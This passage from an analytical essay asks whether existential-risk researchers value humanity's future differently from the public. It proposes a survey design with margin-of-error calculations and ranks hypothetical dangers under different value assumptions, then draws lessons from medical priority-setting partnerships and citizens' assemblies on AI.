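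### A model study

Such a poll is expensive, so an ordinary survey should come first. It could include 300 researchers from a published list and probability samples of 500 members of the public in each of four countries: the United States, Britain, India and Brazil. The team would average the four national results to keep one country from dominating. The average would not represent world opinion, but it would be much broader than the existing evidence.

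The main question would be Parfit's, with the long-term outcomes stated. Respondents would read that if a catastrophe killed 80 per cent of humanity, the survivors would certainly recover, and humanity would then live for another million years in a world about as good as today's. They would also read that if the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no more people. They would then say whether going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead was worse than going from 80 to 100 per cent dead. This wording keeps the main advantage of the utopia version without describing a future free of sadness.

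Four further questions would test other parts of the dispute.

| Subject | Question | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Technological stagnation | Would you accept a 1-in-10 risk of extinction to avoid a peaceful million years without any major inventions? | A value gap about stagnation |
| Present and future lives | Would you save 1,000 people today or 2,000 people in 100 years, if both programmes were certain to work? | A value gap about when people live |
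| Likelihood | How likely is human extinction by 2100? (Half answer in percentages and half in odds.) | A belief gap |
| Spending | Would you give more of a fixed budget to preventing extinction or to health care? | A priority gap, whatever its source |

The stagnation question would address the most distinctive part of the techno-utopian approach, which earlier surveys left out. A respondent who accepts the risk and maximises expected value must think that a world without inventions would lose more than a tenth of the future's value. Afterwards, respondents would restate the facts in their own words. The team would publish results with and without those who misunderstood or disbelieved the facts, because excluding them could create or hide a gap.

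The margin of error for a difference between two percentages is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group giving a certain answer and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. If the team repeated the survey many times, about 95 per cent of the results would fall within this distance of the true difference. The margin is widest when both shares are 50 per cent, which is the case shown in the next table.

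| Researchers | Public | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,000 | 6.1 points |
| 300 | 4,000 | 5.9 points |
| 600 | 2,000 | 4.6 points |
| 300 | 500 (one country) | 7.2 points |
| 28 | 213 (the 2019 British comparison) | 19.7 points |

Doubling the public sample would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample of researchers. Extra money would be better spent persuading more researchers to reply. Weighting the public's answers would widen the margin of error a little, for example to 6.3 points if it made 2,000 people as informative as 1,300.

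The team should also decide in advance how large a difference has to be to matter. Ten points is a reasonable minimum, because that was the typical difference between the British and American publics across the five versions of the question that Schubert and colleagues put to both. It would be odd to call researchers' values unrepresentative if they differed from the public's by less than the two publics differ from each other.

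The team would count a gap only if the difference remained above 10 points after subtracting the margin of error, and would count no gap only if it remained below 10 after adding the margin. With a margin of 6 points, the possible results would look like this:

| Observed difference | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 14 to 26 | A gap |
| 12 points | 6 to 18 | Some difference, but perhaps too small to matter |
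| 3 points | −3 to 9 | No gap of 10 points or more |

A difference of more than 16 points in either direction would establish a gap, and one of less than 4 would rule it out. Anything in between would require a larger study. This rule prevents the common mistake of treating the failure to find a significant difference as proof that two groups agree. Only the main question would decide the verdict. If the team treated all five questions as equally decisive, two identical groups would have about a 23 per cent chance of showing at least one statistically significant difference, assuming independent answers.

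Researchers are probably younger, better educated and more often male than the public, so the team should report the gap between their views both before and after adjusting for age, education and sex. Suppose 35 per cent of the public are graduates, and that 40 per cent of graduates and 25 per cent of other people find extinction uniquely bad. The figure for the whole public is then about 30 per cent. If all researchers are graduates and 70 per cent of them find extinction uniquely bad, the gap is 40 points before adjusting for education and 30 after, so education accounts for 10 points of it.

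To adjust for all three characteristics, the team would divide the public into groups such as women under 40 with a degree, calculate the result for each group, and average these results in the proportions found among researchers. Some groups would be small, so the team should recruit extra people from the groups most common among researchers. The margin of error would still grow, to 6.8 points if only the 700 graduates in the example were comparable with researchers. A separate sample of 300 academics from other fields would help show whether any remaining difference is specific to existential risk researchers or common among researchers in general.

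The adjusted figure should be reported alongside the original one. If researchers' values differ from the public's because the field recruits mostly young, male graduates, the gap is still real, and Cremer and Kemp could reasonably regard it as part of their complaint. The adjustment helps show what causes the gap and whether wider recruitment might narrow it.

After the main comparison, half of each group would read a reminder about humanity's long-term future, and the other half would read a description of what 6.4 billion deaths would mean for the victims and survivors. Everyone would answer Parfit's question again right away and once more three months later. If the reminder moved the public towards the researchers, and the description moved the researchers towards the public, part of the gap would come from what each group usually thinks about. These comparisons would be less precise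 than the main one, with a margin of error of about 9 points for 150 researchers and 1,000 members of the public.

ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project already under way, funded by the US National Science Foundation until April 2028, that will use nationally representative surveys and experiments to study public attitudes to extinction and global catastrophes. The investigators also plan interviews to learn how people understand the questions. They do not mention surveying existential risk researchers, but another team could put the same questions to researchers on a published list at much lower cost than starting from scratch.

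## What a gap would mean for research agendas

If a well-designed survey found that researchers and the public value the future differently, the finding's importance for research would depend on how sensitive the field's priorities are to the values behind them. Those priorities can shift a great deal when the values change, even if every probability stays the same.

### Ranking three dangers

A funder might have to rank three dangers: a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, and a 10 per cent chance that technology permanently stops advancing but nobody dies. The table gives the expected loss from each, in lives or their equivalent.

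| What the funder assumes | 1% chance that 80% die | 0.1% chance of extinction | 10% chance of stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people now living count | 64 million | 8 million | 0 |
| 10¹⁶ future lives count too, and survivors always recover | 64 million | 10 trillion | 0 |
| Future lives count, but there is a 20% chance that survivors never recover and humanity loses its future | 20 trillion | 10 trillion | 0 |
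| Future lives count, survivors recover, and a future without new technology is worth 5% less | 64 million | 10 trillion | 50 trillion |

Each danger ranks first under some set of assumptions. Extinction overtakes the 80 per cent catastrophe once the funder gives weight to more than 56 billion future lives, about seven times the present population. That threshold is well below Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, but the ranking depends on how many future lives a funder expects as well as how much the funder values them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the median college graduate expected only 9 billion more births and the median expert 135 billion. Two funders who counted every future life equally but held these different forecasts would rank extinction and the 80 per cent catastrophe in opposite orders.

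The third row also depends on a belief about whether survivors would recover. The 80 per cent catastrophe is ten times as likely as extinction, so it becomes the worst danger if survivors have more than a 10 per cent chance of never recovering.

Stagnation enters the ranking only if unrealised technological potential counts as a loss. In this example, stagnation is a hundred times as likely as extinction, so it ranks first if it would remove more than 1 per cent of the future's value. Someone who hopes for settled galaxies and digital minds would say it removes nearly all of that value, while someone who would prefer a world with fewer inventions might count it as a gain.

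The probabilities are invented, but real research topics resemble each danger. Work on how to feed people after a nuclear war darkens the sky mostly concerns the first. Research on pathogens that could reach everyone, on AI systems that escape human control, and on refuges is closer to the second. The third covers questions such as whether a world government might ban invention forever, or whether a pause in AI development could become permanent. A funder needs more than expected losses to set a budget, because it also has to know how much of each loss a grant would prevent. But the expected losses do show that a field's choice of topics can depend on a value judgement that researchers never state in their publications.

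### Responding to each kind of gap

If the two groups differ only in what they believe, the remedy is better evidence and clearer communication. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although it also covers collapse and permanent dystopia. Researchers could easily avoid this confusion by publishing a separate figure for each outcome. They should also be ready to change their own minds. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was a sixth of the experts', so persuading the public to accept the experts' figure might spread a mistake.

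More evidence will not close a gap in values, because a person who counts only the living can accept every probability in the table and still put the 80 per cent catastrophe first. Researchers can, however, disclose their assumptions and show what follows from different ones. Cremer and Kemp want the field to distinguish clearly between risks that look threatening under a broad range of values and those that look threatening only under a particular notion of humanity's potential. In the example, the first two dangers belong in the first group and stagnation in the second.

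Researchers who report results under several sets of values could choose sets that favour their own conclusion. They can reduce this problem by reporting the points at which the ranking changes, such as 56 billion future lives or a 1 per cent loss from stagnation, so that readers can work out their own ranking. Disclosure does not determine who gets funding, and whether the public's values should determine it is a separate dispute.

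Sometimes the groups may share values, and even agree on how likely each danger is, but want to fund different things. The difference must then come from other beliefs, such as what prevention costs, who will pay, and whether the people in charge will do what they promise. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from a technical university in Lausanne, includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Asked who would develop and use AI responsibly, 57 per cent had high trust in universities and research institutes, and 10 per cent in technology companies. A voter could fear AI as much as any researcher and still oppose a safety programme run by the companies. Moving the programme to a university might do more to win her support than another report on the danger. (Only about a tenth of the people invited answered the survey, so the exact percentages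 are uncertain.)

### Separating the risks from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp's own proposals mostly address a value gap. They first want to divide the subject into four areas:

- extinction ethics, the study of how good or bad human extinction would be
- existential ethics, the study of which forms of society are good or bad, both now and in the deep future
- catastrophic risks, the study of what contributes to global catastrophes and how likely they are
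- extinction risks, the study of what contributes to human extinction, including lesser catastrophes, and how likely it is.

In the example, people working in the last two areas would supply the probabilities and the death tolls, and people working in the first two would argue about the 10¹⁶ future lives and the 5 per cent loss. The main benefit is that anyone could use the science. A government that cared only about its living citizens could use the 0.1 per cent figure without accepting a theory about the value of posthuman life. Critics could also challenge one part without rejecting the whole.

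Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the separation can't be complete. Somebody has to decide which probabilities are worth estimating. Even the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, such as the death of 10 per cent of humanity, reflects a view about which disasters deserve their own category. Judging whether a remedy is proportionate also requires a view about what makes a society good, since surveillance might prevent a catastrophe and still not be worth living under. And a funder with one budget has to consider all four areas together.

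The change would matter most for stagnation, which would no longer appear on a list of risks beside nuclear war. People who consider it an existential risk would first have to argue, as a matter of existential ethics, that a peaceful world without new inventions is a disaster. Some researchers may resist this because the term "existential risk" attracts attention and money, but it would require an argument for the claim that is in dispute.

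Cremer and Kemp also want the field to adopt methods from climate science and disaster research. Analysts in those fields study the hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and the harm that the response might do. Cremer and Kemp give the example of a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme doesn't look like a global catastrophe on its own, but if a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster.

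This reform could change priorities without changing anyone's values. If such research showed that societies often fail to recover from combined shocks, the estimated chance of permanent collapse after an 80 per cent catastrophe might rise above 10 per cent, the level at which that catastrophe overtakes extinction as a priority. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone now knows enough to draw a sharp line between disasters that humanity would recover from and those it would not. They are probably right, and their doubt applies to any confident ranking, whether their opponents' or their own.

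### More varied people and money

Cremer and Kemp write that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field at its highest levels. They want people with different values, beliefs and disciplines to join it, and they want flatter institutions with fewer conflicts of interest. More varied funding would help reduce those conflicts, because a researcher who had offended one donor could apply to another. But it would take a lot of money. A new donor who gave $50 million a year to AI safety would add only about 11 per cent to the estimated 2025 total from Coefficient Giving and Longview.

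Wider recruitment seems more likely to improve the field's estimates than to settle its disputes about value. Cremer and Kemp rely on research by Hong and Page about how accurately groups solve problems. A team of engineers, historians and farmers might well estimate the chance of recovery better than a team of philosophers. It is less clear that their variety would help them find out whether a world without new technology is 5 per cent worse or no worse at all, though they would be less likely to leave the question out.

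In the last proposal, Cremer and Kemp want recommendations for reducing risk to go first to deliberative assemblies, where ordinary citizens hear evidence and discuss it, and then to a wider group of citizens for approval. They report that people often become more concerned about a danger, and readier to act, after deliberating like this. Citizens' assemblies on climate change, for example, have recommended laws against ecocide and changes to many policies. Cremer and Kemp also take the complaint that the public is far too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power as a sign that citizens don't neglect catastrophe. But if the complaint is fair, an assembly might also block a technology that would make people safer.

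### Patients and medical research

For two decades, medical researchers have tried letting other people set the agenda. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2003, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in "priority setting partnerships", each usually devoted to one condition. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, there have been more than two hundred of these partnerships.

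A partnership begins with an open survey of the questions people want research to answer. An information specialist groups similar questions and removes any that existing studies have settled. Patients, carers and clinicians vote for a shortlist of up to 30 questions, and workshop participants agree on the ten most important. They discuss and rank the questions in small groups over up to three rounds, and the organisers change the groups' membership between rounds so that no single group dominates.

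*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) measured how far these lists differed from what researchers were doing. It classified the 126 treatments mentioned in the first 14 partnerships' priorities and compared them with the treatments in random samples of clinical trials that recruited patients in Britain over roughly the same period. The table uses the corrected figures from the paper's erratum.

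| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological treatments | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Other, such as exercise, psychological therapy and education | 59% | 32% | 3% |

This is a priority gap, and different values explain at most part of it. Companies test drugs because they sell them. Drug trials are also easier to design than trials of physiotherapy or counselling, and the register of trials may miss other kinds of study that suit those treatments better. Some questions had not occurred to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. A funder then paid for a randomised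 trial of them.

That trial is a clear success, but it may not be typical. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020), 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships described the results. The partnership on hearing loss had counted nine funded projects on its priorities. Parents of disabled children became co-investigators on a study of incontinence after pointing out that the survey the funder requested would miss what families do about it. But seven years after the partnership on Lyme disease, no British study had addressed its list. Researchers generally used the lists to strengthen applications for work they already planned, and Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had changed plans to take up a priority. They also knew of no formal audit of how many priorities had received funding.

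In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British studies of childhood cancer to the 23 priorities set by a James Lind Alliance partnership. The studies were funded between January 2020 and July 2025 and were worth nearly £113 million. Studies worth £94 million addressed the first priority, finding effective and kinder treatments. Five priorities received no funding, including the children's own first choice, which was to make hospital a better place to be, with better food, internet access and toys.

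The match is looser than it appears from the £94 million. "Effective and kinder treatments" is broad enough to cover most laboratory work on cancer, and 85 per cent of the studies in that group had not yet reached patients. Some of Staley and colleagues' interviewees worried about researchers who present a favourite project as fitting a broad priority. On the other hand, the partnership began collecting suggestions only in 2020, so funders chose some of these studies before the final list was available. Better hospital food may also depend more on managers than on researchers.

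The paediatric emergency medicine paper describes how, in 2015, a network of British and Irish researchers in that field drew up a list of 60 questions without involving any patients. Later studies have addressed most of the questions, which the researchers who wrote the list were able to study themselves. Members of the public who drew up a list of existential risk priorities would not be able to do the research, so their list would probably change little unless a funder had committed money to it beforehand.

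The public's knowledge would also differ from that of patients. Patients know from experience what it is like to live with asthma, and can tell researchers which problems matter. Citizens have no experience of extinction, but they could judge which losses are worst and which risks are worth running.

### Assemblies on AI and other global risks

Citizens' assemblies are better suited to that task, because their members hear from experts before they decide. The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held one on AI in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people at randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 who completed a questionnaire, 177 volunteered for four days of meetings, and a weighted lottery selected 40 of them.

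The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and included fewer people on the right. The lottery corrected some of this, lowering the share of university graduates from 49 per cent of the volunteers to 38 per cent of the final group. But all 40 people in that group were willing to give up two weekends to talk about AI, and the lottery could not correct for that.

The assembly adopted 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of what humans and AI produce, and responsible use. The proposals included a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime.

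One of the assembly's five headings is about work, but none is about losing control of AI. Yet in the questionnaire beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 per cent of the choices, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9 per cent. The assembly's members did say in their preamble that they wanted to limit AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously, but they did not make this a separate programme.

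They may have thought that Switzerland could do more about jobs than about runaway AI. The speakers may also have influenced them. On the first day, they heard about the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. They then discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation with two members of parliament. The final report lists no talk that day on extinction or loss of control.

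As for results, the organisers plan to publicise the proposals and explore how future debates might use them. They report no change in policy or research funding so far. Elsewhere, there have been more proposals for assemblies than assemblies:

- Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) presents five options for global deliberation on AI, including regional panels that would send delegates to international summits.
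- An Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, as SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* records. It had to repeat the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a meeting of stakeholders, rather than randomly chosen citizens, that led to a call for a permanent British assembly.

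Outside AI, *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes a Global Citizens' Assembly on climate change and food, which combines one group meant to represent the world's population with local meetings that communities organise themselves. That design suits existential risk better than a national assembly does, but the global assembly's recommendations are only intended to send "a clear signal" to people and institutions, who may ignore them. No assembly of randomly chosen citizens appears to have ranked existential risks or divided a research budget among them.

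### Cost, capture and secrecy

Deliberation takes a lot of time. The Swiss assembly used 160 days of its members' time, not counting staff and speakers. Staley and colleagues found that some medical partnerships were exhausted and out of money by the time they had agreed on a list, just when they needed to persuade funders to act on it. The field could probably afford to do better, since one per cent of Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety in 2025 would be about $4 million. Consulting the public on every grant would still be wasteful, so it makes more sense to seek its views on broad priorities and on the policies that impose the greatest risks or restrictions.

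Organisers can also steer an assembly towards their own interests. *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that decisions about experts, agendas and final reports are often opaque. The Swiss case shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. The EPFL AI Center helped organise and pay for the assembly, and one of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory talk. The assembly proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. Members also viewed AI more favourably by the end.

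None of this proves that anyone manipulated the assembly's members. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and learning about a technology may reasonably make people like it more. But members can judge only what they hear, and are unlikely to notice a subject that no speaker raises. An existential risk institute that ran an assembly on its own funding would invite the same suspicion. It would be better for an outside body to run the assembly and let the field's critics and defenders each choose some of the speakers.

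Sensitive information poses a problem that most medical partnerships don't face. An assembly on engineered pandemics could not safely publish instructions for making a pathogen, and its members might have to accept an expert's word that one is feasible. This limits what they can check, but they can still decide whether they would accept constant surveillance in return for a lower risk. Secrecy also has dangers. Cremer and Kemp argue that the United States used the threat of nuclear war to justify unprecedented secrecy, which weakened democratic control of the military and may have done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Researchers who withhold details from an assembly should therefore have to explain why to someone independent.

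### Unfamiliar risks

The objection most relevant to choosing research topics is that the public may overlook dangers it has never met. Few British adults, for example, named AI as a likely cause of extinction without prompting. One of Staley and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that patients would never suggest some basic science questions that could be key to medical progress. A commenter on *the odyssean process*, a forum post about citizen deliberation on catastrophic risks, thought that assemblies work well for moral questions such as abortion but might do badly on these risks. The commenter drew a comparison with planning in Britain, where residents notice the building site next door more than the wider benefits of new homes.

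The comparison is fair to a degree, because people do find immediate harms easier to picture, as their answers to Parfit's question suggest. But ranking existential risks is also partly a moral question. In the example of the three dangers, citizens could say how much future lives matter and whether stagnation is a loss, while specialists estimated the probabilities and the chance of recovery. The specialists would also add any dangers nobody had suggested, much as a medical partnership's information specialist removes questions that research has already answered.

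A funder could also limit the influence of the public's list. None of the charities whose staff Staley and colleagues interviewed had decided to fund only partnership priorities, and in open competitions reviewers treated the lists as one criterion among several. A donor to existential risk research might reserve a third of the budget for topics an assembly had chosen and leave the rest open to researchers' own proposals. The reserved third could fund topics the public cared about but researchers had overlooked, while researchers could still use the rest to study dangers the assembly had missed.
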